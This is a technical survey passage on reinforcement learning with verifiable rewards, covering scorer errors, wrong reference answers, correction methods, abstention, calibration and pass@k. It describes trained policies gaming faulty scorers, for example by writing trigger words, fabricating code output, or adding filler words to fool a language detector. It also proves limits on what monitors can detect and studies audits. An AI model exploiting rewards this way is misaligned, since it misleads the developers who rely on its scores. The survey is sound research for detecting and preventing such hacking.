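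The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and, with some probability, flipped every test result for a whole group at once. Late in training, the clean runs passed an average of 89.0% of tests on 90 validation problems. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% flipped it was 2 points lower. These differences are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

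Performance dropped sharply at higher flip rates. The best scores averaged 0.817 with 40% of groups flipped and 0.599 with 50%, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Even the model with 50% flips improved on its starting score of 0.487, although J was zero. The flips didn't affect the penalty for missing code blocks, so the policy could still learn the format.

They then compared four ways of flipping 10% of the results. The scores are from the end of training.

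| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Although J is 0.8 in all four noisy rows, flipping results separately for each response did more harm than flipping them for a whole group. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are unreliable, but the pattern has a clear mathematical explanation.

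If a scorer error flips a whole group, each reward r becomes 1 − r and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one. When f is 10%, nine groups in ten give the correct update and the tenth gives the opposite of its correct update.

Individual flips also create false signals in groups that should have none. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and all 16 responses in a group are wrong. A whole-group flip makes every reward 1, so the advantages are still zero. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is an 81% chance that at least one response gets a reward of 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is +3.87.

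Errors in real rule-based checkers are partly correlated across responses to the same problem. For example, a reference answer in an unusual format can cause a checker to reject every correct response to that problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on responses in the same group of eight, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem appeared, whereas a real scorer usually repeats its mistakes. In a more realistic test, they replaced code execution with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on real tests reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but the decline with the smaller judge looks very different from the slow, steady learning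 that random errors produce.

### Errors the policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studies systematic errors in a controlled setting, using addition and subtraction of decimals. The earlier problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 comes from this study. Because an exact scorer is easy to write for this task, the researchers could plant errors in the training scorer and still measure the oracle reward at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses per problem and no repeated problems.

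The study sorts the results into four outcomes:

- Ideal: the scorer makes almost no errors, and the oracle reward rises normally.
- Delay: the oracle reward rises more slowly but reaches a similar level in the end.
- Plateau: the oracle reward rises and then stalls well below the ideal level.
- Collapse: the oracle reward falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The next table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training with each kind of error.

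| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects responses with a LaTeX display formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
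| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, "delay" understates the effect in some results. When the scorer rejected half of OLMo's correct responses, the model was still 13.5 points behind clean training after 500 steps.

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. It stopped writing display formulas, after which the scorer judged its answers correctly. With the scorer that rejected English, Qwen answered in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify it. But if the scorer rejected every answer in one subject area, the policy would have no way around the error and could learn nothing there.

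When a scorer produces false positives, the policy earns no extra reward for correcting those answers. With a scorer that accepted answers within 10% of the true value, almost every wrong response was passing by about step 50. Nearly all groups then had zero reward variance, so learning stopped while the policy was still giving many approximate answers.

#### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

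Both words guarantee a reward, but "python" did more damage because it changed how the policies solved the problems. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. For the example problem, one such response gave the output as about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

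The study measures this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here A* is the advantage response y would get from a perfect scorer, and the average covers only responses that contain the trigger. C(t) is positive if these responses tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

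To see whether this predicts the outcome, the team chose 51 three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses. They trained a separate model for each phrase with a scorer that accepted any response containing it. Four examples show the main patterns:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
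| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. They are part of normal correct solutions, so the policy learned them along with the arithmetic, and the reward then gave it no incentive to improve. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

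Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage had little effect. The false reward seems to make the phrase more common, while learning to solve the problems seems to make it less common because the phrase usually appears with wrong answers. If the phrase is rare enough, the second effect apparently dominates before the policy learns to exploit the false reward.

The trigger also has to work reliably for training to collapse completely. When a response containing "python" passed 80% of the time, the collapse was only partial, and at 50% training was almost normal. Trying to solve the problems eventually succeeds about 90% of the time, so the model probably has little to gain from a trigger that works half the time.

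#### Why the starting error rate doesn't predict the outcome

At the start, "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, so J was about 0.85. Under the random-error model, learning should have been only slightly slower than normal. The scorer that rejected English started with J near zero because it rejected almost every correct response, yet Qwen, at least, still learned the task. In both cases, the policy changed the scorer's error rate.

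Tracking J during training wouldn't solve the problem. A scorer with no false negatives can't have a negative J, however many wrong responses it accepts. The random-error model would therefore predict that accuracy won't fall, but with "python" it fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The prediction fails because the random-error model gives all wrong responses the same chance of a reward. Here one kind of wrong response always passed, so training could move the policy toward it and away from correct solutions.

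Removing some of a scorer's errors can make the outcome worse. Halving the range of accepted wrong answers, so that only overestimates or only underestimates passed, reduced the initial false-positive rate but also lowered final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The true value is the safest target when the range extends to both sides of it, but a one-sided range puts the true value at the edge, so aiming slightly too high or too low becomes safer.

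The effect of a scorer error also depends on the starting model, so a scorer that worked for one model may not be safe for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty scorer did it no harm. However, accepting approximate answers made that model collapse instead of plateau, probably because it could already get close to the right answer.

### Wrong reference answers

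A perfect checker still makes systematic errors if its reference answer is wrong. Two studies seem to disagree about how much such errors matter. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean training. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that current methods can't make up for bad labels.

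Earlier claims that models learn well from entirely wrong labels relied on data that included correct labels. Zhu and Kang started from an existing set of "incorrect" reference answers, taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's supposedly wrong answers to DeepScaleR problems. They checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct. They then used GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify, a language-model judge and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems.

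Training the same model on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave these results:

- With every reference wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on harder competitions.
- With 10% of references wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points, and it grew steadily with the share of wrong references.
- With every reference wrong, the model did no better than one that earned its reward just for writing a box.
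- With random integers as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

J doesn't predict these outcomes either. When every reference was wrong, training slightly raised the model's first-attempt accuracy. J is negative in this case because the scorer rejects all correct responses and accepts some wrong ones, so accuracy should have gone to zero. Responses that reach a familiar wrong answer still contain a boxed answer and probably many valid steps, and the policy can use both on other problems. Using random integers as references did far more damage, even though J is close to zero because they almost never match a response. The rare rewards presumably went to responses that reached an arbitrary number by bad reasoning.

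The wrong references also caused harm that was harder to see. The policy earned about two and a half times as much reward as in clean training, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. Its responses became shorter and less varied. With several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

#### Reconciling the two results

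The main difference is which wrong responses earn a reward. A flipped question rewards every wrong response, and these may have little in common beyond being wrong. Zhu and Kang's references instead reward a specific mistake that the model already tends to make. The reasoning behind that mistake may well recur on other questions, so the policy can learn it. Zhu and Kang also object that random flips model RLVR poorly, since RLVR uses a fixed rule that gives the same response the same reward every time.

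The measured losses are closer than the two conclusions suggest. Flipped rewards lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.8 points at 40% noise, and wrong references caused a loss of a little over 3 points at 50%. Most of the first study's rise from 4.82% probably came from learning to present answers in the expected way, since Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B before any training, using a different prompt. Relative to 64.6%, clean training gained about 11 points and noisy training about 7, so the noise removed roughly a third of the improvement.

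The tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that results from noisy rewards on Qwen2.5 often don't transfer to Llama or OLMo. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will tolerate 40% noise.

Real datasets can have error rates this high. Zhu and Kang examined 600 questions from BIRD, a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected labels. The models could revise their queries over several turns during training, so the drop in score may differ in a single-turn environment.

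### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, some algebra can undo their average effect. Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods by Cai and colleagues (2025). A backward correction replaces each reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect scorer. But the two possible rewards are 1/J apart, so individual updates become very noisy when J is small.

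Normalizing the rewards within each group would cancel this correction, so the trainer has to apply it afterward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* points out that the correction then has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. It can make up for slow learning but can't identify which rewards were wrong.

A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives accepted responses a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1. Here b is 0.2, so the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, a wrong response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore discourages wrong responses relative to correct ones. A trainer can estimate b during the run by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small verifier model.

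In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted false negatives depended on format. With real verifiers, the corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

The forward correction fails when reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates, and with half of the references wrong it still didn't consistently beat plain GRPO. On the BIRD questions, it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below training on corrected labels. The correction uses an average noise rate, but when half of the references are wrong, the false-negative rate is 100% on those problems and close to zero on the others. Because the correction treats both kinds of problem the same way, it keeps rewarding the wrong answers. None of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey tested either correction against false positives that a policy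 can learn to trigger.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Neither the algebra of J nor Mroueh's idealized analysis, in which all accepted responses keep the same relative proportions, can explain how false positives displace correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what changes when one set of weights produces all the responses, so that making one kind more likely affects the others.

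They assume that the scorer accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that a response is accepted and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 20% to 40%, the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.36, although the reward has gone up. In general, correctness falls whenever

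$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses are accepted.

To find out when the share of hacks grows, Moya and colleagues split responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). Write v for the direction in weight space that increases the log-probability of a group fastest. In the limit of very small training steps, the ratio of hacks to correct responses changes at the rate

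$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(v_H-v_G)\cdot(v_G-v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H-v_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term, leakage, measures whether the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. It can be positive or negative. For example, a solution and a hack might both need a neat boxed answer, and the hack might be easier to box.

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q, so hacks influence training more as they become more common. This creates a feedback loop because the policy generates its own training data. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose throughout training when hacks started as 10% of accepted responses. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. This is consistent with the finding that a trigger's initial frequency can determine whether training collapses,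 though the two studies measure frequency differently.

#### What the training data can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring rewards, responses and gradients can't, in general, detect hacking without some other information about correctness. Two worlds can have the same prompts, scorer and starting policy, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The scorer gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same data. A monitor that sees only this data will therefore raise false alarms in the first world as often as it flags hacking in the second.

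For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are wrong, even if it is certain that some are, or to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer. This includes the KL penalty and other limits on how far the policy moves, since they don't depend on whether a response is correct.

These results are less discouraging than they sound, because designers usually know something about the task that the reward leaves out. They can tell without an oracle that an empty response is wrong or that a list of labels isn't a general rule. But that knowledge has to come from outside the training signal, for instance from people reading samples or from a stricter scorer.

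#### Using audits

An audit supplies this information by checking whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to correct each update, lowering the probability of hacks that the audits have found. They remove the part of this correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises, so any probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses.

In one test, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Before RLVR, the model was fine-tuned on 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses.

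After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

Partial auditing probably worked because the hacks were similar. Copying the hint works on every prompt, so penalizing it in a few responses discourages it in all of them. If each wrong response had a different flaw, as with Zhang's leaky tests, auditing a quarter of them might affect the rest much less. The mathematical guarantee is stricter than the experiment because it requires the audits to cover every hack the policy produces.

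A simpler option is to replace the faulty scorer with an accurate one for some of the training steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this on its arithmetic task and found that using the accurate scorer once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay. This only slowed the collapse caused by a harmful trigger, and preventing the collapse required using the accurate scorer on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger, a habit learned from the faulty scorer, but combined it with correct reasoning.

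## What a correct-answer reward does not pay for

A reward for correct final answers leaves out much of a response's quality, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If every correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, the policy gets no extra reward for admitting ignorance, reasoning soundly or finding a second solution. Training may improve these behaviors as a side effect, but experimental results differ on how often it does.

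### When guessing is free

If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, a guess gets an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" gets 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They were writing about benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The argument also applies to RLVR, which uses the same grading as a training signal.

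A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. Answering with a probability q of being right then earns

$$q - c(1-q), \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a positive expected reward when confidence is above 50%. Raising the penalty to c = 3 raises that threshold to 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of +0.2 when c = 1 and −0.6 when c = 3.

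In GRPO, the policy doesn't have to state its confidence for this to work, because the group supplies an estimate. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The advantages are:

| Response | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 responses) | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.26 |
| "I don't know" (2) | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Wrong (4) | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

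A third of the attempted answers are correct, which is below both thresholds, so either penalty reinforces abstaining. If four of the six attempts had been correct, a penalty of c = 3 would still reinforce abstaining, but c = 1 would discourage it.

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, the threshold is again 75%, and GRPO computes the same advantages as with c = 3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of credit in RLVR. Moderate amounts significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

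If the scorer gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", the policy loses nothing by guessing instead of abstaining. This reward is therefore not a penalty with c = 1, although it may look like one. The policy also has to abstain occasionally before any reward can reinforce abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt, since no single model can be best for every threshold unless the prompt specifies which one applies. Models can follow such an instruction, though not precisely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B changed how often it abstained based on the stated threshold, but its confidence affected whether it abstained only about two thirds as much as it should have. With no stated threshold, it abstained when its confidence was below about 39%.

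### Rewarding accurate confidence

A designer can also ask for a confidence estimate and score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = s - (q-s)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The policy therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success and, since p² rises with p, by choosing the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, reporting q = 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting q = 1 gives 0.20.

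With some other measures of confidence, the policy could gain by being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, also rewards honest estimates, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

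Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the policy often had incomplete evidence. The next table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

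| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the calibration error nearly equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tasks, as expected if the model claims nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence.

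The comparison is a little unfair, because this model was not trained to state its confidence. For a stronger baseline, the team trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, so the Brier reward did slightly better without a second model. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

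On mathematics, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). The model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, with an average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Problems that have no answer

Whether abstaining can earn a reward also depends on the prompt set. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt included an instruction to box "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But every problem had an answer, so following this instruction never earned a reward.

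The models largely stopped following it. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. One problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. Nobody can identify the number without knowing where the list starts, which the problem doesn't state. The trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

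Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by deleting a key fact or making it vague. On these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares training without and with the replacements.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
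| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model did not refuse often until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Higher shares usually reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a fraction m of the problems has no answer, and the policy can't tell which ones. Refusing earns m on average, and answering earns (1 − m)s, where s is the success rate on problems that do have an answer. Refusing is then better whenever

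$$s < \frac{m}{1-m}$$

This limit is 11% when m is 10%, 43% when m is 30%, and 100% when m is 50%. Real policies refuse less than this because they can often tell the difference, but the incentive to give up on hard problems grows quickly with m.

Some of the replacement problems were also flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of o3-mini's versions to be unanswerable. Some of the others may still have had a solution, in which case the reward trained the policy to refuse solvable problems.

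Refusals also spread to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these questions rose from 1% to 94%. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The results therefore do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The reward also gives nothing for refusing a solvable problem that is too hard for the policy. It trains the policy to spot defective questions. A designer who also wants the policy to admit its own limits needs to add a penalty for wrong answers or a confidence score.

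### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. In one physics question from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misread two magnets as attracting when their south poles faced each other, yet still chose the right option. A scorer that checks only the answer would give that response full reward.

Answer-only rewards can still favor sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this under one main assumption. Let α be the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and v the share of responses with valid reasoning. The pass rate is vα + (1 − v)β, so relative to the group's mean, the average rewards are

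$$\text{valid: } (1-v)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{flawed: } -v(\alpha-\beta)$$

GRPO makes valid reasoning more common if responses with valid reasoning are more likely to reach the correct answer (probability α) than responses with flawed reasoning (probability β). For example, suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and the share of responses with valid reasoning is v = 0.3. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the mean reward is 0.41. Valid responses average 0.49 above that mean and flawed ones 0.21 below it, but about a third of the rewarded responses still contain flawed reasoning.

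This is the random-error result in another form. The answer check is an imperfect scorer of reasoning, with a false-positive rate of β and a false-negative rate of 1 − α, so α − β is its Youden's index. The theorem has the same weakness because it treats all flawed reasoning alike. If a shortcut reaches the right answer 95% of the time and valid reasoning does so 90% of the time, the shortcut earns more reward on average, and training will favor it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pretraining can violate their assumption.

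#### Evidence that reasoning improves

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times. Among responses with correct answers, the share with valid reasoning rose throughout training, starting in the first few steps.

The reasoning improved slowly, though. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is correct, the update no longer favors the valid solutions, so an answer-only reward can stop improving the reasoning well before it is sound.

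In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni and Kalwar (2025) also found fewer errors in the steps of mathematical solutions after RLVR, especially on problems that only the trained model could solve. They caution that steps can be consistent with each other without adding up to a valid solution.

#### Evidence that the reasoning may not matter

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model uses its written reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

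In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, such as puzzles and matrix operations. After training, the reasoning influenced the answer less on 19 tasks and was less sufficient for reaching the answer on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks that ended with low scores on both, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first, so the reward had improved the answers without requiring useful reasoning.

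These findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem. If a model can already answer a problem without reasoning, valid reasoning gives it no advantage, and α − β is close to zero. Competition problems are harder to answer without reasoning. The two teams also measured different things, since reasoning can be logically valid and still have no effect on the answer.

A little supervised training helped on eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 written solutions per task, with the final answers left out. During the RLVR that followed, the reasoning's influence score reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning. With enough examples, final accuracy also improved.

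Adding either measure to the reward produced similar improvements in the reasoning, with about the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR. Rewarding sufficiency could teach a model to copy the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when paraphrases of the question were removed before scoring.

Other work rewards the quality of the reasoning directly. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own criteria for good reasoning, and the reward combines these with correctness. This method beat ordinary RLVR on average, with larger gains at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion. But any such reward gives the policy another scorer to exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that rewarding individual steps can lead to needlessly long reasoning.

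### Success within several attempts

The reward goes to each response separately, so a second method for solving a problem earns no more than a repetition of the first. It also doesn't matter whether successes are spread over many problems or concentrated on a few. Pass@k measures this spread. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and for a single problem with pass rate p it equals

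$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a policy solves one problem 5% of the time and another 55% of the time. After training, it never solves the first and solves the second 90% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RLVR with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

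In one of Yue and colleagues' own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. The team concludes that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to find but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its original at every k.

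Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, produced similar results. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the original. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

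#### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can also solve problems by luck. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The original Qwen model caught up with the DAPO-trained one when only the answer was checked. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on easier problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

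Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses, by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the original model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. They found the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

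The programming results make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but the hand checks cover too few AIME problems to show whether it explains the AIME results. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they used a language model as the checker, and the reasoning also had to be complete to pass. Part of the gap they found may therefore come from the trained model writing out more of its steps.

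#### Differences between starting models

Zeng and colleagues found a clear exception in their SimpleRL-Zoo experiments. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, RLVR raised Mistral-Small-24B's pass@k by 13 to 30 points at every k up to 128. Training also raised the share of responses in which the model checked its results or went back to try another approach, from almost zero to about 50%.

Yue and colleagues tested the Qwen and Llama models from SimpleRL-Zoo, but not the Mistral model. The larger Qwen models already showed much of this behavior before training, so RLVR had less to add. This could plausibly explain the disagreement, although the original Mistral model might still catch up with more than 128 attempts.

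In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-0.6B with a template that discourages it from thinking before it answers. Forty steps raised its accuracy on new MATH problems by 26.4 points. They then shifted the untrained model's weights in a single direction, which they found by analyzing its own responses without using correct answers or rewards. Only the size of the shift came from a trained model. The shift raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made responses about four times as long, which suggests that much of the improvement from RLVR came from a habit the model already had.

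The rest of the change from RLVR added another 8 to 12 points and made the model better at recovering from mistakes that the researchers had planted in partial solutions. It also raised the success rate within a few attempts by shifting probability among responses the model could already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both results suggest that a higher average score can come largely from using existing abilities more often, though neither sets a limit on what larger or longer-trained models could learn.

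## How much of a measured gain is better answers

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark before RLVR and 70% after it. It may now answer more questions correctly. But it may also have given many of the same answers before training, in a part of the response that the evaluation program didn't check. Or it may have memorized the test problems during pretraining and only become better at recalling the solutions. To tell these cases apart, researchers can score the same responses in a second way, train with rewards that carry no information about correctness, and test on problems newer than the model.

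### Scoring the same responses twice

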